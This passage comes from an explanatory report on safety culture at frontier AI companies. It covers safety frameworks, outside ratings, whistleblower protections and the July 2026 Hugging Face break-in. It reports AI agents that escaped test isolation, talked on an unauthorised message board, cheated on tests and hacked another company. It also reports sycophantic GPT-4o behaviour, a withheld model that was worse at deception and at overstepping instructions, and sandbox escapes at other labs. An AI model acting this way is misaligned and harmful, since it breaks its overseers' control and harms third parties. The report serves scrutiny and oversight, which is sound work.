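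So the rules did slow Astra down. It is harder to tell how much they constrained the final decision, because the framework's standard is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, with no numerical threshold. In one set of tests that used known tricks to get forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Whether a failure rate of 8.5% is low enough depends on the other safeguards behind the model and on who is judging. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework in August, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The new version may well be stricter, but changing the rules while a borderline model awaits a decision makes it hard for outsiders to know which standard the company applied.

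Outsiders cannot be sure who does the testing. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

Some of these promises now have legal force. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine a company up to $1 million for each breach of it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, issued in May 2026, covers the company's duties under Californian and European law. Its Preparedness Framework remains in place and sometimes goes further. Fines give companies a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to promise less.

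### What outside graders measure

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% for a practice it never mentions, 25% for one it covers in part, and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. Vague wording lowers the score, so "we will pause" scores higher than "we may consider pausing". Two researchers gave the first scores and two others checked them.

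Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI second with 33%, and the Abu Dhabi company G42 third with 24%, though SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. The median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. But a company that copied the best of the twelve companies' provisions on each point would have scored 54%, so most were promising much less than others in their industry already had.

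The gap was widest in governance, which covers who decides, who can object and who checks. Seven of the twelve frameworks, including OpenAI's, contained nothing about internal audit. Anthropic promised a roughly yearly outside review of whether it had followed its procedures, but not of whether they worked. All twelve companies scored 0% on whether they promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

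Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on risk culture. Stelling and colleagues gave NVIDIA the top mark, 75%, for promising to build "risk-aware practices" into engineers' daily work, interview engineering teams about early warning signs and hold regular safety drills. Anthropic got 50% for compulsory information security training, as did xAI for saying it might survey employees about important future developments in AI.

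These marks are based only on companies' documents. A company could easily copy NVIDIA's wording, and a laboratory where engineers argue about danger every day would score nothing if nobody had written that down. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limit and give xAI as an example of poor follow-through. The company had committed to sharing test results, then released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without the usual report on them. A draft of its framework had also set specific limits on dangerous abilities, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework, published the next month, omitted those limits.

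The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, uses broader evidence for its AI Safety Index. A panel of experts grades each company in areas such as safety research, published test results and planning for a loss of control over advanced AI. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the others a D or worse. No company scored above a D on planning for loss of control.

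The two assessments agree on the leaders but differ on the other companies. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, because Meta's framework describes threats in more detail and DeepMind's has more loopholes. The Index puts DeepMind well ahead, so a company's rank depends a good deal on whether the grader counts promises or research. Neither assessment surveys employees, so neither measures safety climate. Companies' actions when a rule or warning became inconvenient are better evidence of their culture.

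### The flattering chatbot

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they typed. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published the following month, OpenAI said the model had also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

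The new version had done well on OpenAI's usual tests, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, so the testers had no score to back up their concern. The company launched the update and later called that the wrong decision.

People inside OpenAI sensed that the chatbot was too flattering before the public did, but the company gave their doubts too little weight. Like the Thiokol engineers, they could not prove their case, though a flattering chatbot is far less dangerous than a failing booster. Meanwhile, the figures showed that customers were pleased, which is the kind of evidence a business has most reason to trust. The Preparedness Framework did not help because it did not cover flattery. OpenAI promised to block future launches over problems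 of this kind, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions.

### Anthropic drops its promise to stop alone

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy was the first framework of its kind. The company committed not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures that kept the risk acceptable. This could have required it to pause while competitors continued. The third version of the policy, published in February 2026, removed the commitment to pause unilaterally.

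Anthropic had already loosened the promise by then. Under the May 2025 version, it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones, arguing that its own model would then add little to the danger.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the new policy in an interview with Time magazine. He said it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while its competitors raced ahead, which is close to Amodei's argument for building AI at all. Anthropic promised instead to publish regular reports on its models' risks and a list of safety goals that the public could judge it by.

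A more general defence of revising the rules is that companies wrote the first frameworks before anyone knew how to measure many of the dangers, so some thresholds were bound to be badly drawn. A company that could never change a rule would also promise very little, or nothing. Anthropic at least explained its reasons at length. Google DeepMind and xAI weakened parts of their frameworks in 2025 without clear justification, according to Stelling and colleagues. DeepMind's earlier version named three internal councils with a role in oversight, while the new one referred only to an "appropriate governance function". The new version also allowed DeepMind to justify a release by how little it added to the risk already posed by competitors' models.

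Critics of Anthropic's change reply that people need a safety promise most when keeping it is expensive. If a company can withdraw the promise as that time approaches, employees, customers and legislators were mistaken to rely on it. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told Time that he worried about a policy without fixed tripwires, because danger could rise gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. Also, if each company may relax its standards whenever a competitor does, one careless company can lower the standard for all of them.

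The critics seem right about what such a promise is worth to outsiders, but companies' actions are less clearly tied to their promises. Anthropic delayed pretraining after it had dropped the commitment, and OpenAI paused training under a framework that leaves the decision to its managers. But these short pauses cost far less than the open-ended halt that Anthropic's old policy could have required. The change tested Anthropic's managers more than its testing staff, because the managers had to decide whether to keep a rule that might become very costly, and they chose not to keep it.

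### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models ran as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own, and OpenAI had tried to isolate them from the internet and from one another. They got past the controls, and some broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for ways to cheat on the test. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). People had previously thought only one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

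OpenAI had received a warning. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. In early July, the agents' activity crashed an internal service. A security team fixed the weaknesses it knew about and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand the significance of agents communicating. Like the FAA at Reagan National, they fixed a fault without recognising the pattern behind it.

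AI models have cheated on tests for years, usually in trivial ways, so a team that saw such behaviour in May might have considered it ordinary and not raised an alarm. That would be normalisation of deviance, although OpenAI's account does not establish that this happened.

OpenAI also ran some of the most capable models in these tests with some of the weakest protection. It left out many of the safeguards that surround the models it sells because it wanted to find out what the models could do, which is a sensible aim for a test. It also didn't use the automated monitors that read models' reasoning in many of its training runs and in most of its staff's work with coding agents. The company later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

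Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came three days later, and on 20 July the company realised that its agents were responsible. By then the attack had been over for about a week.

In response, OpenAI is setting out more clearly when staff must escalate a concern, which teams have to respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. After the most serious alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The company now trains models without an internet connection and can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

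Such measures cost money. Constantin reported that the new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, at a company that was already short of computing power. OpenAI also moved staff from other work to security and safety, and kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. A company that wanted only to look responsible could have done less. But the incident had embarrassed OpenAI in public, and it is harder to tell whether the company will keep paying for the monitors after several years without another incident.

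The organisational part of this story relies almost entirely on OpenAI's own account. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices. They took no fee and read the agents' messages and reasoning. OpenAI was more open than it had to be. It shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and twice invited the investigators back when they had questions or found gaps in the data.

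But OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators said that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions without a note in the text. They also admitted that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some of their judgment calls while drafting. Their remit did not cover how OpenAI had investigated the incident or what it planned to change. The NTSB, by contrast, can demand records from an airline or the FAA and question the people who ignored a warning. Forlini (2026) observed in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything about the incident.

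Other companies have had similar trouble. Anthropic and Meta reported that models had escaped their sandboxes during internal tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The UK government's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by models during cyber tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. METR has urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, and aviation has done both for decades.

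### The model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, as Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was worse than the previous model on deception and on overstepping its instructions. It also sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe. Beaumont called the decision a delay, but Zeff reported that the company would instead work on making later models safer.

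This time the testers' doubts prevailed. They had a stronger case than the people who had found GPT-4o slightly off, because OpenAI now had tests for the behaviour that worried them and could show that the new model did worse than the old one. The episode therefore does not show whether OpenAI would keep its 2025 promise to stop a launch because of an impression alone. By the time of GPT-6 Astra, the company had also introduced an alignment test that could block a model before its own staff used it, according to its *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra*.

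The framework's thresholds do not explain the decision either. GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and OpenAI released it with extra safeguards. The thresholds measure what a model can do, but the company held back the next model because of how it behaved. Someone had to decide that a drop in honesty was serious enough to give up a launch, and this kind of judgment depends on culture.

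OpenAI could probably bear the loss. It already had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and it expected its later models to be more capable than the one it gave up. After a summer of reports about AI agents out of control, releasing a model that its own researchers distrusted could also have hurt its business. A company that needed the model to catch up with its rivals would face a much harder choice.

On the day the decision became public, OpenAI also proposed a stricter rule for itself. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Ideally, these documents would become safety cases, the detailed, evidence-backed arguments that nuclear and aviation companies already write to show that a system is safe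 enough. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration, since nobody yet knows how to make one as rigorous for an AI model as for a reactor.

A safety case is only as reliable as its test results, which depend on employees willing to report bad news. Eleven days after the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra became public, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust, an account they dispute.

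## How can an employee raise a safety concern, and what protects the person who does?

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not doing enough to secure and monitor its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation. An employee in that position can drop the matter or take it to an internal hotline or safety committee, the board, a regulator or the press.

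### From a manager to a newspaper

Most employees first raise a concern with a manager, who then knows who raised it. The employee risks a poor review, a missed promotion or removal from a project. Such retaliation is hard to prove because managers also do these things for ordinary reasons. American companies can dismiss most employees for any reason the law does not specifically forbid. California's AI safety law, SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids them to dismiss some safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger to a superior.

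SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports, to give the person who reported a monthly update, and to pass reports to officers and directors at least once a quarter. But anonymity gives little protection in a small team. If only four people have seen a test result and one of them argued about it on Tuesday, everyone can guess who reported it on Wednesday. A safety committee will also often want to question the person who made the report.

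Directors can overrule the chief executive, but they usually have to ask managers whether a complaint is true, so managers may learn who made it. An employee who complains to the board may therefore be risking their job. A dismissed researcher loses any unvested shares, which can be worth more than the salary. A researcher on an H-1B, the usual American visa for skilled workers, generally has 60 days after dismissal to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country.

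A regulator can keep an employee's name from the employer, though the details of the report may identify the employee. SB 53 protects reports to California's attorney general and to federal authorities. A 2016 federal law also protects people who confidentially give trade secrets to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law.

A journalist can promise a source anonymity, but the company can check its own records to see who opened a document. SB 53 does not cover disclosures to the press, and the source may lose their job and be sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement. Publicity can still achieve what an internal warning did not. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats took up the two employees' emails in a letter to Altman on 29 October. They pointed out that OpenAI had not mentioned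 the warnings when it answered an earlier letter about the break-in.

### When the danger is legal

Whistleblower laws mostly grew out of concerns about fraud, pollution and unsafe workplaces, which statutes already prohibit. California's general law, for example, protects an employee who reasonably believes that the employer is breaking a law or regulation. That description fits an accountant who finds false invoices, but it may not fit a researcher who thinks a new model deceives its testers too often, because no American statute limits how often a model may deceive.

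Legislators could protect any sincere warning of danger, but that would make it hard for a company to fire someone who disclosed real secrets on a hunch. They could instead list the dangers that count, but the list would miss any that nobody had foreseen. Most proposals for AI seek a compromise by protecting reports about sufficiently serious dangers that are made to a short list of people.

### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

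In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, which is pay they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in OpenAI's approach to safety, refused to sign, although he estimated that the shares he could lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

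Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause. Vox then published company documents containing such provisions, including some he had signed. OpenAI dropped the threat and released most former employees from their promises. A clause like this can work even if the company never enforces it, because a former employee who needs the money has good reason not to risk losing it.

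A month later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Only seven gave their names, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. They argued that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

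- Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish critics by withholding vested pay.
- Staff could raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- Companies would support open criticism, and let current and former staff speak publicly about risks as long as they protected trade secrets.
- Companies would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

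The last principle is the most contentious because it would let an employee decide that the internal process had failed and then release information the company considers secret. Its defenders can answer that the principle would rarely apply at a company whose internal process worked.

### The law in December 2026

SB 53 and the European rules have given AI employees more protection than they had when the 13 signed their letter. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. It appears not to have become law, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless this Congress passes it.

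| | California: SB 53 | EU: Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act | US Congress: AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff | Employees and contractors, current or former |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law, security flaws, and failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
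| To whom | A superior, a colleague with power to investigate, the attorney general or a federal authority | The company or a public authority; the public in limited cases | The company, federal regulators or Congress |
| Remedy | Court orders against retaliation, and legal fees for a successful plaintiff | Compensation and interim relief under national law; the employer must justify the dismissal | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

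SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The law's definition of a covered employee excludes an engineer whose job is to make models run faster, even if that engineer notices something alarming. It also excludes contractors, even those whose job is to test models.

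SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a company that breaks its own framework also breaches the law. An employee who can show that the company skipped a promised test has a protected complaint, but one who thinks the promised test was inadequate has a much weaker one. A vague framework therefore leaves staff with less they can safely report.

If a case reaches court, the employee must show that the protected report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. These rules help employees a good deal because companies rarely write down a retaliatory motive.

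European protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act began on 2 August 2026. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a dangerous model may well breach European law even if it doesn't breach US law. An employee may go public if the company and the authorities fail to act in time, or if the danger to the public is imminent. But a researcher fired by an American company in San Francisco could struggle to use European law to get their job back.

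### What the companies promise

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, published in 2024, lets staff report concerns to a manager, the legal department or an anonymous line, and forbids retaliation against people who report in good faith. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets any employee use the same channels to report a breach of the framework.

Anthropic's May 2025 policy lets staff anonymously report possible breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Complaints about the officer can go to the board. The company promises that no non-disparagement clause will stop people from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause exists, a clear reference to OpenAI's earlier use of such clauses. xAI's 2025 framework says much less about raising concerns and mentions protection for staff who report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. Google and Meta rely mainly on general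 codes of conduct, which treat concerns about a model like any other workplace complaint.

These policies partly cover the first two principles of the Right to Warn letter. None protects someone who gives confidential safety information to the public after internal routes have failed. Under these policies, the company also investigates complaints about itself and decides whether the person who complained did so in good faith.

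### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it later named as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni, who tested models for misalignment, had also worked on that investigation. Wang co-led the programme on safety cases. OpenAI first said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

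A week later the researchers published a letter to three bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI: the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny that their dealings with outsiders went beyond what their jobs authorized. They also deny leaking a story to The Information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They argue that the leak damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits to such designs.

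Each of them described a different dispute. Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and a guard then took his badge and walked him out. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*, the company told him only verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job. In the letter, the researchers say that OpenAI was still writing its rules for the investigation while the work was under way.

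Balesni had been negotiating with people at other companies about keeping models' reasoning readable, so that humans and automated monitors can check it for signs of bad intentions. He says he did this in discussion with directors and senior executives, kept his own managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a post in which he says he believes OpenAI fired the three researchers for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

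OpenAI gave Wang access to an executive's email account for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. The executive's messages appeared among her own in her inbox, and she opened a sensitive one by mistake. She says she told the executive within minutes. If this account is complete, she made the kind of honest mistake that a just culture protects.

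OpenAI says the account is incomplete. On 9 October it said publicly that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". A spokesperson described a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). A research leader praised the three in an internal memo and denied any retaliation. When TechCrunch asked which policies they had broken, the company did not answer directly.

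On 22 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of the three had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, on the messaging app Signal. OpenAI had not approved Signal for such use but told the newspaper that this was not the only reason for the firings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). Disappearing messages look bad in an investigation because nobody can later check what they contained, but many people in computer security use them routinely to limit what a thief could read on a stolen phone.

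OpenAI has not disclosed what information the three researchers mishandled, who received it, or whether other employees broke the same rules and kept their jobs. The last question matters most for judging the company's motive, because the researchers may have broken a real rule and OpenAI may also have enforced it against them because they had become inconvenient. A record of earlier warnings, or of similar dismissals among staff uninvolved in safety, would support the company. The researchers say that nobody asked them about one circulating allegation, about a memo to the board.

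The House Democrats asked OpenAI what the researchers had shared, why that justified firing them, and whether the company had fired anyone else for raising concerns. They set a deadline of 13 November. They also wanted Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information and to keep the company's most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place.

OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in 2024, when it fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. In his account, which thezvi discussed in the blog post *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner sent directors a memo criticising the company's security, and OpenAI later fired him over a safety planning document he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. He said such contact was a normal part of safety work at the company, as Korbak and Balesni did two years later. OpenAI denied that it dismissed him because of his warnings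 to the board.

### Confidentiality and the outside auditor

OpenAI has good reasons to guard its information. A description of a security weakness could help an attacker, and a rival could copy a training method. The company also cannot investigate a leak if its staff discuss sensitive work in disappearing messages. When an employee privately decides which secrets an outsider may see, the decision affects thousands of colleagues.

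An auditor, however, needs more than the documents a company chooses to provide. During the summer, METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing an older version of OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found weaknesses in it. OpenAI told METR that it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its current systems, but METR had not checked this. An engineer who works on the system could quickly tell an auditor which fixes were solid and which were hasty. If employees think they could lose their jobs for talking to an auditor, the auditor will hear only the company's official answer.

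Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) had raised this problem before the dismissals, in a letter to OpenAI on 9 September that cited new reporting suggesting the company might have limited the independent audit of the break-in. Three days later, according to the researchers, Altman publicly promised to give independent evaluators continuing access like that of employees. The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to retreat from that promise, and asked the company to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups.

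SB 53 probably covered Korbak and Balesni as employees, but it does not name METR or Redwood among the recipients of protected reports. The law could protect an employee who warns an OpenAI executive about a catastrophic danger, but not one who gives the same warning to an auditor the executive hired. Legislators could close this gap by adding accredited auditors to the list of recipients.

Companies could provide much of this protection without a new law. They could bind auditors to confidentiality, give auditors and staff a channel for raising concerns that keeps records, and name someone who can decide within hours whether a document may be shared outside the company. They could also let auditors interview employees without a manager present. These rules would also protect the company, because anyone who bypassed the approved channel would have little excuse.

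OpenAI is still working with outsiders. In a memo, the research leader endorsed the three researchers' recommendations, and in late October the company said it was completing contracts with outside safety assessors. On 2 November it announced that researchers from Cathedral Systems would join a security project and work with its teams and models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). These arrangements will be more useful if the assessors can talk freely with the staff who know where the problems are.

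### How often do whistleblowers suffer, and who speaks up?

Estimates of retaliation vary widely, mainly because researchers have studied different people. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Among the employees who had exposed a fraud under their own names, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their duties change significantly. Their allegations became major public scandals, so these employees had probably provoked their employers more than most whistleblowers do.

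Broader surveys include people who raised smaller matters internally. In a 2008 study, A. J. Brown and colleagues surveyed Australian public servants, and about 22% of those who had reported wrongdoing said managers or colleagues had treated them badly as a result. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American non-profit, found a rate of 79% among US employees in 2020, up from 44% three years earlier. Its definition of retaliation includes slights such as being left out of decisions, and nobody checked whether the reporting had caused them. An AI researcher who quietly takes a concern to a manager is more like the Australian public servants than the people in the fraud cases, but the reverse is true of one who goes to a newspaper.

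Fear is only one reason employees stay silent. In a 2003 study, Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, 85% of whom recalled a time when they had felt unable to raise a problem with a superior. Many feared being seen as troublemakers, and some thought that speaking up would change nothing. An anonymous hotline addresses the fear, but it doesn't help an employee who expects managers to ignore the report.

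Money seems to encourage people to come forward. In American health care, people who expose fraud against the government can claim a share of what it recovers. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of fraud cases in that industry, compared with 14% in others. This would be difficult to copy for AI, because a warning that prevents a disaster produces no recovered money to share.

Surveys that ask staff whether they would report a danger are poor predictors of whether they will. In 2005, Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran combined 26 samples with almost 19,000 people. Personal traits and working conditions predicted the intention to blow the whistle better than they predicted actual whistleblowing. The three researchers' claim that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak is plausible, but it comes from people who have left the company. A better test would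 compare how many concerns OpenAI's remaining staff raised before and after October, and how many of those concerns led managers to change something.

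## Should people who fear AI take jobs at the companies building it?

Some of the people who worry most about AI work for the companies that build it, and others refuse to. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Joe Carlsmith explained why he had taken a job at Anthropic, though he put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits and wrote that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, 2026). Some of his colleagues publicly endorsed the warning and stayed at the company.

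People who agree that AI is dangerous can still disagree about whether to work at the companies building it. In an essay for the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander asked listeners to imagine oil companies and environmental campaigners as a single "fossil fuel community" whose members went to the same parties. He wrote that AI already worked like that, since two of the biggest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI. Defenders of the arrangement prefer a comparison with aircraft, because the people who build a plane also work on stopping it from crashing. The aircraft comparison is better if engineers can learn to make AI safe while building it, while the oil comparison is better if the main hope is to delay AI.

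### Access to the best models

Studying how a powerful model behaves requires access to one, and employees can study a model before its release, with far more computing power than most outsiders can afford. Bilal Chughtai, who collected arguments on both sides before joining a safety team at a frontier AI company, adds that research helps only if it changes a system that matters. An outsider has to hope that the company's staff will read a paper, believe it and use it, whereas inside the company a manager is responsible for persuading them. Carlsmith's work would be hard to do anywhere else, since he helps design the document that sets out how Anthropic's model Claude should behave.

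But a good deal of important research began outside the companies. Redwood Research pioneered "AI control", methods for safely getting useful work out of a model that may be trying to deceive its developers, and the companies later adopted them. Outsiders also sometimes get access, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI in 2026, though largely on the company's terms.

Joe Rogero, who advises software engineers against working at frontier AI companies, makes the more damaging objection that if a safety result can also make models more capable, a company will use it for that. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop it to make models do what people want. It also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell, which brought in money for bigger models.

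*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, accepts the example but guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk on balance. It also acknowledges that people disagree sharply about which research has done so. Rogero thinks the companies are so far from being able to control superhuman systems that their safety work mostly serves as an excuse to carry on. Carlsmith is nearly as gloomy about the plans, which he describes as getting lucky or having AI systems solve the problem for us. He still wants the research done, because a pause would be of limited use if nobody used the time to learn how to build AI safely.

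### Would someone less careful take the job?

A person's counterfactual impact in a job is the difference they make compared with whoever would otherwise have taken it. If a worried researcher turns down an offer, the company will probably hire the next person on its list, who is likely to be less worried. That would leave the company's staff, on average, a little less concerned about safety. One commenter extends this argument to capabilities work, the research meant to make models more capable, arguing that the same code would get written anyway and a worried engineer could at least object to how the company used it.

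80,000 Hours doubts that taking a harmful job makes little difference because somebody else would otherwise do it. A company offers the job to the candidate it expects to do the work best, so if the work is harmful, that candidate is likely to do more harm than the runner-up. High salaries and rapid hiring also suggest that good candidates are scarce, so an extra one probably increases the total amount of work done. And most people think it is wrong to do something harmful even when somebody else would have done it.

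The argument also counts against safety researchers who rely on it. Chughtai points out that many more people want jobs on these safety teams than the companies can hire, and that the runner-up may be almost as good as the person hired. If so, a researcher who joins adds little and might achieve more in a job that nobody else wants.

Remmelt Ellen, a critic of AI companies, objects to treating the choice to take these jobs as an individual one. If a whole community refused them and said why, Ellen argues, outsiders would notice that the people who know most about the danger no longer vouched for the companies. Ellen would rather see "less talented sketchy-looking people" take the jobs. This could work only if the refusal were widespread and public, since outsiders wouldn't notice one researcher quietly declining an offer.

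Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, told Robert Wiblin in a July 2025 interview that if everyone who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow slightly but the result would be bad on balance. He expected people who did not care about the danger to take over the investment and much of the talent. He is married to Anthropic's president and said that he is not a neutral party. His prediction depends on most other AI developers not wanting to slow down. By September 2026, chief executives of frontier AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Such calls are easy to make, but they make it harder to assume that a company's rivals would not slow down.

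### Ten people in a hurried company

Buck Shlegeris (2025), in *Ten people on the inside*, argues that even if a company pays only lip service to the danger and only ten of its employees take it seriously, those ten could substantially reduce the risk. They would have little political capital, so their precautions would have to use few resources and create almost no extra work for anyone else. The company would tolerate the ten employees as long as that was easier than firing them. They could also collect evidence of danger and adopt methods that outside researchers had designed for teams with few resources.

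Shlegeris imagines the ten having about 3% of the company's computing power. Several people who replied to him, some of whom seem to know such companies well, thought this was far too high. One expected a third of 1%, though he thought even that would be enough for useful work. His larger objection was that almost every useful precaution interferes with other people's work. Even finding out what another team is doing means interrupting busy people, and a company may keep its teams apart to prevent leaks. The one exception he allowed was software that checks afterwards what AI agents have done inside the company.

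The Hugging Face break-in supports both sides. Monitoring of this kind would have raised the alarm beforehand, so a mundane precaution could have made a large difference. But the monitoring that OpenAI later added costs far more than a group of ten could spend without the finance department noticing, and executives had already put speed ahead of two employees' warnings. The ten may not get a budget until there is an embarrassing incident, in which case much of their value lies in having a workable plan ready.

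Shlegeris usually advises worried staff against leaving a company where few others share their concerns, because their departure would leave the company to people who aren't worried. He thinks this argument is much weaker at Anthropic, where many employees would already try to put reasonable precautions in place.

### Influence over rules and leaders

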